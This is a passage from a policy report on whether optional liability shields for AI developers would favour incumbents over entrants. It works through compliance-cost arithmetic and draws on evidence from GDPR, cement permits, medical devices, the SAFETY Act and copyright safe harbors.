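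A start-up with $50 million in assets would spend 8 percent of them on the same programme every year. The programme would cost nearly twice as much as GPT-3's training run. But a company that small could not train a frontier model, so the cost matters more to companies that build on existing models, and to a well-funded newcomer if the shield's conditions delay its launch.

### Whether AI tools are making compliance cheaper

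AI should be reducing these costs, and for paperwork it probably is. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* argues that human experts cannot keep up with fast-changing systems, and that developers will have little choice but to automate the checking. AI may also help estimate the costs. The American Enterprise Institute's *How much might AI legislation cost in the US* calls official-style estimates "notoriously unreliable" and tries asking chatbots to play compliance officers and estimate the hours needed. This is an easy way to get a number, but it can't replace figures from a company's accounts.

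Testing has not become cheaper so far. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen sharply, while the total cost of running benchmarks has stayed level or risen. This is probably because developers test their newest models, which cost more to run and work longer on each task. To cut costs, *EarlyEval* tries to predict whether an agent will succeed before it finishes a task, and *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* tests agents on fewer tasks. These methods work well for comparing two agents, but they are riskier in a safety test, where the point may be to find a failure that occurs once in a thousand tasks, because the failure could occur in a task that was skipped.

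Automation can shift a cost from labor to computing instead of removing it. In the METR investigation, models did work that human investigators would otherwise have done, but the computing cost $400,000. If the price of a given level of model ability keeps falling, a similar inquiry should be much cheaper in a few years, unless the systems under investigation become harder to investigate at the same rate.

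### How compliance costs vary with company size

The best general evidence on compliance costs comes from Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic's *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States* (2023). They scored 19,636 job tasks by how closely each relates to regulation, then combined the scores with wage data from about 1.2 million American workplaces from 2002 to 2014 to estimate the share of each firm's wage bill spent on compliance. The average was between 1.34 and 3.33 percent, depending on how broadly they defined compliance work.

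The share was highest for mid-sized firms with around 500 employees, about 47 percent greater than for the smallest firms and 18 percent greater than for the largest. Large firms save money by giving the work to specialists. Small firms pay less mainly because many rules exempt them or set lighter requirements for them, and Trebbi and colleagues found no evidence that lax enforcement played a sizable part.

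This contradicts a common claim by business groups. The National Association of Manufacturers (2023) estimated that federal rules cost manufacturers with fewer than 50 employees $50,100 per employee, against $24,800 at those with 100 or more. In its breakdown, the whole gap comes from environmental rules, which can require expensive equipment. Excluding those rules, the smallest manufacturers pay $9,400 per employee and the larger ones $12,300. The two studies therefore disagree less than they seem to. The lesson for AI is that a rule's burden on small firms depends on whether it requires a large fixed outlay and whether it exempts them.

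If a shield sets the same conditions for every developer, small AI developers would not get the exemptions that small American firms usually get. The data also exclude companies that gave up before opening. Trebbi and colleagues did not separately measure the one-time cost of learning the rules and setting up a compliance system, which may deter newcomers most. They also did not count outside lawyers and accountants, which is a minor omission in most industries but could matter for AI safety conditions that require an outside audit.

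### Why a company with little to lose gains little from a shield

A court can order a company to pay $1 billion, but victims can't collect more than the company has. In his 1986 article *The Judgment Proof Problem*, the economist Steven Shavell analyzed how this limit affects incentives. A company that can lose at most $50 million treats a $1 billion disaster as a $50 million one, so it takes too little care and does too much of the dangerous activity. It also has less reason to buy liability insurance, because much of the coverage would benefit victims rather than its owners.

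Suppose a precaution costs $1 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $1 billion disaster from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. It prevents $5 million of expected harm a year, so it is worth having. Under strict liability, a company with $50 million in assets would reduce its own expected payments by only $250,000 a year, so it skips the precaution. It would need $200 million in assets to break even. A negligence rule can lower that threshold, because a company that takes reasonable care owes nothing. If reasonable care requires the precaution, buying it removes the company's entire 1 percent risk of having to pay, and the precaution pays for itself once assets pass $100 million.

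Even the largest developers are judgment-proof for a big enough disaster. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that tort law cannot give a company a financial reason to avoid harms larger than everything it owns, and that judges sometimes limit liability for very large harms because they consider full liability unfair or undesirable. The effect is much stronger for a small company because it becomes judgment-proof at much smaller harms.

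This leads to a simple formula for what a developer gains each year by qualifying for a shield:

**net gain = (chance of a ruinous claim × the smaller of damages and assets) + legal fees saved − compliance cost**

The chance is the yearly probability that the developer loses a lawsuit that the shield would have blocked. The compliance cost includes only spending on work the developer would not have done anyway.

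### The sum for an incumbent and an entrant

Suppose a developer faces a 1 percent chance each year of $1 billion in damages, compliance costs $4 million a year, and there are no legal fees. An incumbent with several billion dollars in assets would have to pay the full $1 billion, so its expected loss without a shield is $10 million a year. Qualifying for the shield would save it $6 million a year after compliance costs. An entrant with $50 million in assets could lose only that amount, so its expected loss is $0.5 million a year. Qualifying would leave it $3.5 million a year worse off, so it stays out of the scheme. With these numbers, only a company with more than $400 million in assets would gain by joining.

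The shield therefore benefits the incumbent and leaves the entrant's costs unchanged. Before the shield, legal risk cost the incumbent $10 million a year and the entrant $0.5 million, a $9.5 million advantage for the entrant. With the shield, the incumbent pays $4 million for compliance and the entrant's cost is still $0.5 million, so the entrant's advantage shrinks to $3.5 million. The entrant would be at a disadvantage in dollars only if the shield were much cheaper or hurt the entrant in some other way.

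It is unclear whether the public should want to preserve the entrant's advantage, which exists because the entrant could pay victims of a $1 billion disaster only $50 million. The victims would bear the other $950 million in losses, in effect subsidizing the small company. A supporter could say that shields only remove an unfair advantage, but they do so by letting the incumbent avoid paying too, rather than by making the entrant pay more.

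The comparison looks worse for the entrant when costs are measured as a share of revenue. Suppose, as in the earlier example of barriers to entry, that the incumbent has $2 billion in sales and the entrant $100 million, and that legal risk costs each of them 0.5 percent of revenue without a shield. With the shield, the incumbent's cost drops to 0.2 percent. The entrant stays out, because compliance would take 4 percent of its revenue, and its cost remains 0.5 percent.

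Which comparison matters depends on where the risk comes from. If it comes from releasing a model at all, the incumbent's $6 million gain doesn't depend on how much it sells, so it has no particular reason to cut prices and the entrant's business is unaffected. If the risk grows with each sale, the incumbent can afford to cut prices by up to 0.3 percent, which would cost the entrant about $300,000 a year if it matched the cut. But in that case, a company with a twentieth of the sales probably also had a much smaller chance of a claim even without the shield. Either way, the direct effect is small for a company that keeps 15 cents of each dollar of sales, as the entrant in that example did.

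### What changes the result

These numbers are illustrations, not estimates, and some changes to them would alter who joins. In the table, each row changes one thing about the example and shows the net gain per year:

| Change to the example | Incumbent | Entrant |
|---|---|---|
| None | +$6 million | −$3.5 million |
| The chance of a ruinous claim is 0.3% | −$1 million | −$3.85 million |
| The conditions cost $0.4 million | +$9.6 million | +$0.1 million |
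| The incumbent already does $3 million of the work | +$9 million | −$3.5 million |
| The shield defeats only one claim in four | −$1.5 million | −$3.9 million |
| The shield blocks 4% of the damages | −$3.6 million | −$4 million |
| The shield also stops a $5 million claim every two years and saves $1 million a year in fees | +$9.5 million | $0 |

A weak shield with expensive conditions would attract no developers. A rebuttable presumption that defeated one claim in four might be roughly that weak. This is a problem for legislators who hope to soften a shield but keep the safety work it requires.

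The row for a shield that blocks 4 percent of the damages roughly represents a disaster spread evenly across the country and a shield that applies only in Illinois, which has about 4 percent of the US population. The incumbent saves $40 million of the $1 billion in damages, which is worth $0.4 million a year to it. The entrant saves nothing, because the remaining $960 million would still bankrupt it. A state-level shield against disasters is therefore worth something only to a company that could pay the remaining damages, even if the shield's conditions cost little to meet.

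Ordinary claims have the opposite effect. A company with $50 million can pay a $5 million judgment in full, so it has as much reason to avoid one as Google does. It also has to pay its lawyers while the case goes on, whether it wins or loses. A shield that covers everyday errors and ends cases early, as the RISE Act's immunity might, is thus worth much more to a small developer than one that covers only catastrophes, like SB 3444. The small developer in the last row breaks even. (A larger company with more customers would presumably face more such claims, so it would gain more than the table shows.)

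The entrant's assets are the hardest number to estimate. If a start-up has $50 million in the bank but investors value it at $2 billion, its owners have far more than $50 million to lose, because a ruinous judgment would probably make their shares nearly worthless. They would value a shield much as an incumbent does. Most companies with a realistic chance of training a frontier model are in this position, which weakens the argument that a shield would keep out new frontier developers. The judgment-proof entrant is more likely to be a small firm that builds on another company's model.

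### How an optional shield can hurt companies without it

The arithmetic so far assumes that staying out leaves a company no worse off than before. That could be wrong in four ways, which probably matter more than the direct costs.

A revenue threshold that exempts small companies from a mandate's duties can exclude them from a shield's protection. New York's law on frontier models has the same $500 million revenue threshold for its heavier duties as California's SB 53, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes that neither law is meant for small developers. If a legislature copied that threshold into a shield, a small company could not get the protection even if it was willing to pay for every test. By the calculation above, a judgment-proof company would lose little from this exclusion in a catastrophe, but the exclusion could matter a lot for everyday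 claims, where the shield is worth about as much to it as to any other developer.

Courts may also treat the shield's conditions as the standard of care, because ignoring what most of the industry does is evidence of negligence. The EU's voluntary code of practice suggests how this could happen. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, describes the code's safety chapter as a minimum standard that may shape expectations for frontier developers worldwide.

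For the entrant in the example, a doubling of the chance of losing a $1 billion case would add only $0.5 million a year to its expected loss, because its assets still cap what it can lose. A doubling of the chance of losing a $5 million case costs it just as much as it would cost an incumbent. If it faced one such judgment every two years before, it would now face one every year, at an extra $2.5 million. A statute can guard against this with a sentence, as the enacted SB 813 partly does by saying that nobody is liable solely for failing to follow its standards. (If the conditions really are what a careful company would do, though, the entrant's new exposure is a good thing for victims.)

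Insurers and customers can make an optional certificate compulsory in practice. A hospital that wants to avoid blame has reason to prefer a certified supplier, and an insurer may charge an uncertified supplier more or refuse to cover it. A Lawfare interview with Brundage lists insurance, purchasing rules and pressure from investors among the ways to spread audits through the market. AVERI's funders include the AI Underwriting Company.

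This could change the entrant's decision. Certification costs it $4 million a year and saves it $0.5 million in legal risk, so the certificate would have to protect another $3.5 million in profit to be worth buying. At 15 cents of profit per dollar of sales, that is about $23 million of sales. A company that sells $100 million would therefore pay for the certificate if just under a quarter of its business depended on it. A company that sells $20 million earns only $3 million before compliance, so it could not afford the certificate even if every customer demanded one. In that case, the cost would keep it out of the market even though the law does not require certification. Larger rivals would also have a reason to encourage customers to demand certificates, a strategy economists call raising rivals' costs.

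Finally, a shield for developers can leave companies that build on their models paying the developers' share of damages. Suppose a start-up fine-tunes a frontier model (trains it further for a special purpose) and sells it to hospitals, where it contributes to a $5 million injury. A jury would put 80 percent of the blame on the model's developer and 20 percent on the start-up. Without a shield, the start-up pays $1 million if the developer pays its share. With a shield, in states where a victim can collect everything from any defendant at fault, the start-up may owe the full $5 million and be unable to recover the developer's $4 million. In states where each defendant owes only its own share, the start-up still pays $1 million and the victim loses the other $4 million.

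The start-up may also become the only target of a suit that would otherwise have focused on the richer developer, and it has to pay for its defense even if it wins. Whether it could get its own shield depends on how the bill defines a developer. *Frontier AI Auditing* counts a company as a frontier developer if it significantly extends a frontier model's capabilities, for instance by further training. Some fine-tuners could qualify under a bill with that definition, though few could afford to, while a typical fine-tuner could not qualify under SB 3444.

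## Whether compliance costs have kept new companies out of other industries

The first American laws on frontier AI are too recent for anyone to have measured their effect on new developers. Economists have measured how other rules affected small and new companies, and some of the effects are large. Most of this evidence comes from the EU's privacy law, American cement plants and medical devices. Those rules were mandatory, whereas a developer can decline a shield, so how each rule hurt small companies matters as well as how much. A start-up can avoid the cost of complying by declining the shield, but that doesn't help if the harm comes from customers moving to bigger suppliers.

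The EU passed its privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in April 2016 and began enforcing it on May 25, 2018. Companies need a legal basis, such as consent, to use the personal data of people in the EU, and must let them see, correct and erase it. Fines can reach 4 percent of a company's worldwide revenue. The law covers any company that targets people in the EU, including American ones, so researchers struggle to find unaffected companies to use for comparison.

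### Websites that kept Google and dropped its rivals

Websites hire outside vendors to sell ads, count visitors and host videos. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, recorded which vendors about 27,000 popular websites used. Their software visited each site's homepage, simulating a French user, once just before the GDPR deadline and 13 more times by December 2018. Within a week of the deadline, the average number of vendors per site fell 15 percent, from 14.5 to 12.4, with most of the cuts in the first few days.

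Small vendors lost the most. Johnson and colleagues measured concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of every company's percentage market share and reaches 10,000 for a monopoly. The index rose 17 percent across all vendors, from 146 to 171, and in advertising it rose from 348 to 436. These numbers are low, partly because sites use several ad vendors at once. The shift toward Google is clearer among sites that had used both its ad platform and a competitor and then dropped one of them. They kept Google 98.9 percent of the time. Without Google and Facebook, the index fell slightly.

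Websites seem to have made this choice themselves, because concentration rose about as much at sites with consent pop-ups as at sites without them. Johnson and colleagues suggest that sites thought the big vendors offered better products or were legally safer. Small vendors may have lost business even though they could afford to comply. An optional shield poses a similar danger if hospitals or insurers insist on certified suppliers.

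The effect had faded by December 2018, when the average site used 14.9 vendors and the overall index was back to 146, although advertising was still about 6 percent more concentrated than before. Weak enforcement may partly explain the recovery, since regulators did not fine any website over cookies until December 2020. It's hard to say more, because the study has no control group and only one scan from before the deadline, and vendor use had been growing for years. The first week's decline is much more credible, since little else could have made thousands of sites drop vendors at once. Johnson and colleagues also cite a study by Peukert and colleagues, which used visits from the United States and likewise found that concentration rose and Google did best. But neither finding is directly about entry, and Johnson and colleagues counted the customers that small vendors lost rather than the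 companies that never started.

### The missing apps

In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. About 100,000 apps had been leaving the store each quarter, and 600,000 left in the quarter when GDPR took effect. In all, about a third of the available apps left, and the number of new apps fell by 47 percent.

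The apps that left mattered little to consumers, since they accounted for only about 3 percent of usage. The owner of an existing app knows what it earns and can close it if compliance costs more, but the developer of a new app has to guess what it will earn. After GDPR, the combined usage of new apps fell by 45 percent relative to the number of Android users, almost as much as the number of new apps did. If developers could guess well, GDPR would have kept out only the apps that were going to fail, and combined usage would have barely fallen. Janßen and colleagues conclude that GDPR kept out future hits along with the failures, and that in the long run consumers would lose about a third of the value they get from apps.

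That reasoning would apply to AI start-ups too, if their success is equally hard to predict. A legislator can't assume that the companies a costly rule deters would have contributed little.

The numbers are less reliable. According to a response from the University of Oxford (2022), Google was removing old and low-quality apps from its store at about the same time. The store lost more than 116,000 apps in one day about two months before GDPR took effect. Apple's store, which was always stricter, had no comparable drop, although GDPR applied equally to its developers.

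Some of the evidence Janßen and colleagues offer that GDPR drove apps out is explained equally well by a purge by Google. The apps that left had received fewer updates, as expected if Google removed neglected apps. They were also more likely to ask for sensitive data, and Google had been threatening to remove apps that did so without a privacy policy. Over a year, 42 percent of apps by EU developers left, and the rates for six countries outside the EU were similar, ranging from 38 to 50 percent. Janßen and colleagues take this as a sign that GDPR had worldwide effects, but a worldwide purge would produce the same pattern.

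The fall in new apps is better evidence, because it happened on Apple's store as well. By late 2018 new apps were arriving on both stores at about half the earlier rate. But the decline began in 2017, well before the GDPR deadline. Developers may have been anticipating the law, or the app boom may have been ending, and without a control group nobody can tell how much of the 47 percent fall GDPR caused. In a survey of 650 German developers, one in eleven said they had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. The survey probably understates the effect because it missed developers who had quit and apps that nobody began to build, but its figure is far smaller than the fall in new apps.

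Apps are also very different from frontier models. One person can write an app in a few weeks, so a few thousand dollars of legal advice can make it not worth releasing. The closest match to an app developer in AI is a small company that builds a specialized product on someone else's model.

### Venture investment after GDPR

Investment data offer another way to measure the GDPR's effect on entry, because a start-up that can't raise money can't enter. Jia, Jin and Wagman compared venture deals in the EU and the United States from January 2014 to April 2019 in *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation on Technology Venture Investment* (2021), assuming that the two would have moved together without the law. The number of monthly EU deals fell 26.1 percent relative to American deals, according to INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study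 Finds* (2021), a news release from the journal's publisher. The drop was 30.3 percent for ventures no more than three years old. The effect was larger in the first six months of enforcement than in the next six, and much smaller in the two years between the law's passage and its enforcement.

The comparison with the United States could overstate or understate GDPR's effect in Europe. If an investor moves money from a company in Berlin to one in Boston, the gap between Europe and the United States widens by more than Europe lost. But American start-ups with European customers also had to comply with GDPR, which would narrow the gap.

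Newer work makes the effect look smaller and more specific. *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jia, Jin and colleagues, 2025) separates deals by lead investor. EU deals led by American investors fell by 20.6 percent relative to deals in American ventures, while those led by EU investors fell by 13 percent, which was not statistically significant. American and EU investors also invested together more often, usually with the EU investor in the lead. A revised version by Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025) uses a stronger design, comparing industries that rely heavily on data with those that don't, in both Europe and the United States. This controls for anything that affected all European start-ups alike, such as a slowing economy. In the data-heavy European industries, funding rounds with American investors and no EU partner fell by 19.2 percent relative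 to the others.

So part of GDPR's effect was to make distant investors nervous about companies they couldn't easily assess. Jia and colleagues explain that young companies were especially hard to assess because courts had not yet tested GDPR's broad principles, and because small companies often copied the approach of the big platforms, many of which announced their plans only around the deadline. The RISE Act's requirement that a developer's model card match those of its "industry peers" could put an AI start-up in the same position, waiting to see what OpenAI and Google publish. A shield with precise conditions might instead reassure investors. The studies don't test that, and all their data end in 2019.

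### Cement, and how to measure a cost nobody reports

In 1990 Congress amended the Clean Air Act, the US air pollution law, and cement plants needed new operating permits. The industry expected each permit to cost $5 million to $10 million. New plants also had to pass additional environmental testing and certification, at about the same cost. *The Costs of Environmental Regulation in a Concentrated Industry* (Ryan, 2012) examines how these requirements affected competition.

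The usual method is to ask engineers what the equipment and paperwork cost. That misses delay, management time and the risk of refusal, so Ryan worked backwards from what companies did. He used records from about 1980 to 1998, and his method has four main steps:

1. From prices, sales and plant sizes, he estimated how much profit a plant makes in a year, given its own capacity and that of its competitors.
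2. He estimated how often companies opened, expanded or closed plants in markets of different sizes, before and after 1990.
3. He simulated the future of a new plant many times over, letting competitors behave as they had in the records, and averaged the profits. This gives the value of entering a particular market.
4. He assumed that a company enters when this value exceeds the cost of getting in. How often companies really entered then shows how often the cost was low enough.

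Suppose that entering a market is worth $50 million, and that companies take such an opportunity about one time in ten. The cost of entry must then be below $50 million about one time in ten. Repeating the exercise for markets where entry is worth more or less traces out the whole range of costs. Ryan found that the chance of a cost below $50 million was 9.6 percent before 1990 and 3.8 percent afterwards. The average rose from $183 million to $223 million, or 22 percent. (Companies that actually build pay much less than the average, because they only build when their own costs happen to be low.)

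Companies opened 15 plants in the sample before the amendments and four afterwards. Ryan estimates that buyers and producers of cement together lost between $810 million and $3.2 billion, not counting the benefits of cleaner air. But established companies gained, because they faced fewer new competitors and their production costs had hardly changed. An engineering estimate would have shown them losing. The certification cost is a barrier to entry in Stigler's narrow sense, since only new plants had to pay it.

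Ryan's estimate of the average entry cost rose by $41 million, four to eight times what the industry said certification cost. Hidden costs might account for the difference, but his method attributes to entry costs any drop in new plants that lower profits don't explain. The Environmental Protection Agency took 12 years to finalize its limits on the newly regulated pollutants, and companies may have held off building until they knew the limits. Ryan assumes they treated the rules as permanent. Plant closures also dropped, from 51 before 1990 to six afterwards. Less competition would explain some of that, but other things were probably changing in the industry as well.

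The estimate is also imprecise, as one would expect from only 19 new plants. The standard error on the increase is $21 million, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to about $85 million, a range that includes the industry's own figure. The direction of the effect is therefore more reliable than its size.

Cement, like frontier AI, has few competitors. It is expensive to ship, so markets are regional, and the median market had only four companies. With so few, losing a single newcomer can noticeably raise prices. Cement also shows that a rule is most dangerous to competition when newcomers must do something that established companies can skip. Illinois SB 3444 has a milder version of this flaw, since its waiver for developers that have already evaluated a similar model spares them only two documents.

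### Medical devices, where someone removed the rules

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has relaxed its approval requirements for some types of medical device and not others. *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers 2023) compared the two groups. It found that in the device types with lighter rules, more companies entered the market, innovation increased, and prices fell for the procedures that used the devices. Innovation increased most among small companies and those with little experience of regulation.

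This is the cleanest comparison available, because the device types whose rules did not change show what would have happened otherwise. Its main weakness is that the FDA did not choose at random which established device types to relax the rules for. It presumably picked ones it thought safe, so the results can't show what would happen if it relaxed the rules for the riskiest. A research brief from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, extends the findings to 2,500 moderate-risk device types and puts the forgone benefits at up to $55 billion a year. That estimate assumes the remaining types would respond in the same way, which seems optimistic.

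The order in which companies seek approval also matters for frontier models. Ariel Dora Stern's 2017 study of high-risk medical devices, *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty*, found that the first company to seek approval for a new kind of device waited about seven months, or 34 percent, longer than those that followed. She estimated that this delay added more than 7 percent to the cost of bringing the device to market. The novelty of the technology explained little of the delay. Approvals were faster once the FDA had published objective guidelines for that kind of device, so the first company waited longer partly because the FDA was still learning how to evaluate it.

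If AI auditors behave like the FDA, the burden would fall on whoever releases a new kind of model first. At the frontier this is usually one of the largest developers, and its smaller rivals would then have a trained auditor and a settled checklist, which is the reverse of entrenchment. But Stern also found that small companies were less likely to go first, which fits with their being less able to afford the wait. A small company with an unusual product, such as a model for reading pathology slides, would bear the burden of going first with its auditor even if its underlying model were old.

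### Why the national figures show nothing

Goldschlag and Tabarrok (2018), in *Is regulation to blame for the decline in American entrepreneurship?*, did not find that heavily regulated industries had lost the most start-ups, a pattern one might expect if rules like these kept many companies out. Regulation was an obvious possible cause to examine because it grew while new businesses fell from 13.7 percent of American businesses in 1980 to 11.7 percent just before the 2008 recession.

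They measured regulation with RegData, which counts restrictive words such as "shall," "must" and "prohibited" in the federal rulebook and uses an algorithm to estimate which industries each passage applies to. Waste management scores more than ten times as high as courier services. But they found that start-ups declined by similar amounts in heavily and lightly regulated industries, and that regulation had no significant link to either business formation or the rate at which companies create and cut jobs. The result was the same when they tested for delayed effects, different kinds of regulation and rules that act through an industry's suppliers.

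But James Bailey and Diana Thomas, using the same data, reported in 2017 that more heavily regulated industries had fewer new companies between 1998 and 2011, and that small companies suffered more than large ones. Word counts are a crude measure of regulation. A sentence that requires a warning label and one that requires a $10 million test can each contain a single "must," and an exemption for small companies may hardly change the count.

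Even if Goldschlag and Tabarrok are right, their result is compatible with Ryan's. They asked whether federal regulation as a whole explains a national trend. The American cement industry had only 116 plants in 2000, so it could lose every potential newcomer without noticeably changing the national figures. The same goes for frontier AI, where only a handful of companies compete. Their result is good evidence against the general claim that regulation kills start-ups, but it is of little help in judging the effect of a single expensive condition in a market with few companies.

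Some rules help newcomers, and supporters of liability shields should make more of the possibility that safety audits would too. Health inspections, for example, may make people more willing to eat at a small restaurant they have never heard of. An audit certificate could do the same for an unknown AI company, whose customers have no other easy way to tell whether its model is safe. OpenAI needs the certificate less because customers already know its name. The certificate would only help small companies that can afford it, and nobody has tested whether it has this effect in AI.

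### How far the evidence carries over to AI

The last two rows of the table describe a demanding AI shield, using the cost estimates given earlier, and the other rows describe the industries above.

| | Mandatory? | Compliance cost next to other costs | Companies before the rule | Relief for small companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web vendors under GDPR | Yes | Not measured | 165 vendors in advertising alone | Lighter record-keeping for some with under 250 staff |
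| Apps under GDPR | Yes | High for a simple app | Makers of 2.8 million apps | Same as above |
| New cement plants | Yes | $5–10 million by the industry's estimate, on top of about $350 million for a large plant | Four in the median market | None for a new plant of normal size |
| High-risk medical devices | Yes | At least 7% extra for the first company, from delay alone | Varies by device | Lower fees, same evidence |
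| Frontier AI developers | No | $4 million a year, against perhaps $1 billion to train a model | A handful | Depends on the bill |
| Companies that adapt others' models | No | 4% of sales for a company that sells $100 million | Many | Often not eligible at all |

Judging by the cost column, compliance costs would probably not deter a frontier developer that could raise $1 billion. Certification added 1 to 3 percent to the price of a large cement plant by the industry's estimate, while $4 million a year is 0.4 percent of a $1 billion training run. If the hidden costs are as large as Ryan's central estimate implies, the real burden is four to eight times the official one, and the AI developer would pay $16 million to $32 million a year. That is 1.6 to 3.2 percent of the training run, although the developer would pay it every year and a cement company pays for certification once.

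The company that adapts someone else's model is in a much worse position. In the earlier example it earns $15 million a year on $100 million of sales, so compliance costs of $16 million to $32 million would exceed its earnings. Under a mandate it would close or never start, as many app developers may have done. If the safety process were only a condition of a liability shield, the company could decline it and keep its $15 million, unless its customers left.

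The web vendors are therefore the most useful precedent, but one difference could help small AI companies. Under GDPR, websites could be fined if a vendor mishandled data, so they had good reason to choose the safest-looking one. A hospital's interests are less clear, because it may have to pay a shielded supplier's share of the damages as well as its own. A well-advised hospital might prefer a supplier that a court can still hold responsible, if that supplier has enough money or insurance to pay. It could also ask a shielded supplier to agree by contract to cover such losses, but a large developer can make that promise more credibly.

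If a shield did keep out frontier developers, the effect would take a long time to show up in the data. Ryan had almost two decades of records from 27 regional markets and still could only say that the cost of entry rose by between almost nothing and $85 million. Frontier AI is closer to a single market, and new developers are rare in any year. A legislature that waits for statistical proof of entrenchment before amending the law could wait for decades. It would learn more, and sooner, by tracking which companies apply for the shield, what they pay, and whether large customers have started to demand it.

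## What earlier liability shields did to safety and competition

Liability shields offer companies something in return for complying, unlike privacy law and the cement permits. Congress has offered several industries protection from lawsuits since 1957, and a few states have tried it with doctors. Economists have measured some of the effects well, mostly for small aircraft, vaccines and medical implants, where they could compare products affected by a law or a wave of lawsuits with similar products that weren't. For the other shields, the evidence shows what happened after the law passed but not whether the law caused it.

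| Shield | Who gets it | What they must do | Who pays injured people |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFETY Act, 2002 | Sellers of anti-terrorism technology | Pass a federal review and carry insurance | The seller's insurer, up to a cap, or nobody |
| Copyright safe harbor, 1998 | Online platforms | Remove pirated material on request | The user who posted it |
| Maine's guideline program, 1990s | Doctors in four specialties | Follow approved guidelines | Nobody, if the defense succeeds |
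| Price-Anderson Act, 1957 | Nuclear operators and their suppliers | Buy insurance and join a pool | The insurers and the pool, up to a cap |
| Childhood vaccine law, 1986 | Makers of routine vaccines | Get a license and pay a tax on each dose | A federal fund |
| Aviation liability law, 1994 | Makers of small aircraft | Nothing, once a plane is 18 years old | The owner, the pilot or their insurers |
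| Implant materials law, 1998 | Suppliers of materials for implants | Meet the buyer's specifications | The implant maker |

### Sellers of anti-terrorism technology

The SAFETY Act is the closest match to the AI proposals because sellers must apply for the shield and pass a review. Congress passed it in 2002, when companies that made scanners or guarded buildings feared that one attack could bring more claims than they could pay. The Department of Homeland Security reviews the seller's product or service, such as stadium security, and decides how much protection the seller gets if terrorists attack a place that uses it.

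The shield has two main levels. A "designation" limits what the seller owes victims to the amount of insurance the department requires it to carry, and rules out punitive damages. A "certification" adds a presumption that the court will dismiss the case. Victims can overcome that presumption only by showing that the seller deliberately deceived the government in its application, according to a law firm's note, Inside Government Contracts' *OSAI Issues Guidance on the Government Contractor Defense for Certified Anti-Terror Technologies* (2015). The seller must also not have made material changes to the technology without approval, a restriction that would be minor for a fence but serious for an AI developer that updates its model every few weeks.

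Victims can sue only the seller, so a stadium that buys an approved scanner is protected too. This avoids the problem of a start-up adapting a shielded AI model for hospitals and ending up paying the developer's share of the damages. This protection also gives customers a reason to prefer approved products.

The department had expected the program to draw 1,000 applications, but by May 2004 it had received 19 full ones and approved none, according to another law firm's note, Crowell & Moring's *Safety Act Red Tape Wins The First Round* (2004). Approvals picked up the next year, with the Department of Homeland Security (2006) counting 68 in the 14 months after March 2005. In September 2006 the department's head of science admitted to Congress that the first application kit had been "overly burdensome" and that repeated requests for information might have delayed some applicants unnecessarily.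 The transcript, the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Helping Business Protect the Homeland* (2007), shows that the simplified kit was 93 pages long, though no applicant had to fill in every page.

The department had released the new kit that August. *Detailed Information on the Science and Technology*, the White House budget office's 2008 assessment of the program, allows a comparison of the fiscal years on either side:

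| | Fiscal year 2006 | Fiscal year 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 104 | 170 |
| Applications from small companies | 44 | 101 |
| Small companies' share | 42% | 59% |
| Approvals | 66 | 84 |
| Average review time | 163 days | 113 days |
| Government's cost per application | $49,057 | $29,493 |

Small companies account for almost all of the growth. Paperwork had probably been keeping them out, but the department also held 44 outreach events instead of 30 that year and put new managers in charge, so it's impossible to say how much the kit contributed. The figures also count applications rather than approvals, and small companies may have been approved less often.

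*SAFETY Act participation grows* (Rusling) reports a cumulative total of 243 approvals under the SAFETY Act program in 2008. An HSToday opinion piece by a member of the program's early team puts the total at more than 1,000 about a decade later. The piece rejects the claim that the shield serves only the "BIG GUYS," but gives no figures by company size.

Applying for SAFETY Act protection is now cheap. The Department of Homeland Security's *Supporting Statement for SAFETY Act* estimates that an application for a designation takes 80 hours, or $8,000 at $100 an hour, and that certification takes another 40 hours. It projects about 130 designation applications a year, with small organizations making up a large portion of the applicants. The true cost is higher because the estimate leaves out the insurance, any outside lawyers and the cost of proving that the technology works. But it would have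 to be hundreds of times higher to reach the $4 million a year that a demanding AI shield might cost, even before spreading it over the five or more years that an approval lasts.

One reason for the difference is that the government does the checking. It pays at least three technical experts and two economic experts to review each application. Under Ball's plan for AI, private bodies would do the checking and compete partly on cost, which suggests that developers would pay.

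The SAFETY Act favors established sellers in some ways. The first approval criterion in the U.S. Code's *Support Anti-Terrorism by Fostering Effective Technologies* is prior government use or demonstrated substantial usefulness. According to the 2006 kit, an existing government purchase could speed up an applicant's review. Representative Bill Pascrell objected at the hearing that this would steer research money toward products ready for sale instead of breakthroughs. The department also refused bids for a large border-security contract if they depended on getting the shield, so a bidder without an approval had to carry the risk itself. A weaker level of protection, introduced in 2006 for technologies still in testing, gave newcomers some help. Approvals of new or developmental technologies rose from 10 to 21 in a year.

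Nobody knows whether the SAFETY Act has made anyone safer. The budget office rated the program "effective," but its measures, such as applications, approvals and processing times, don't show whether an approved technology stops attacks or would have been sold without the liability protection.

The courts have not tested the shield either, because it applies only after the secretary of homeland security declares an attack to be terrorism. The casino company MGM tried to invoke it after the 2017 mass shooting in Las Vegas, since it had hired a certified security firm. According to ABA Journal's *MGM Resorts uses an obscure law*, a lawyer called this the first test of the act in 15 years and thought MGM was wrong because the department had not designated the shooting as terrorism. MGM agreed in 2019 to pay the victims up to $800 million, which ended the dispute before a court could rule on whether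 the shield applied.

### Online platforms and copyright

The copyright safe harbor shows how a cheap condition for a liability shield can become expensive. Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, a platform does not owe damages for pirated songs and films that its users post, as long as it names a contact for complaints, promptly removes material when the owner complains, bans repeat offenders and doesn't ignore piracy it knows about. Registering the contact costs $6 every three years. The law explicitly exempts platforms from having to search for pirated material.

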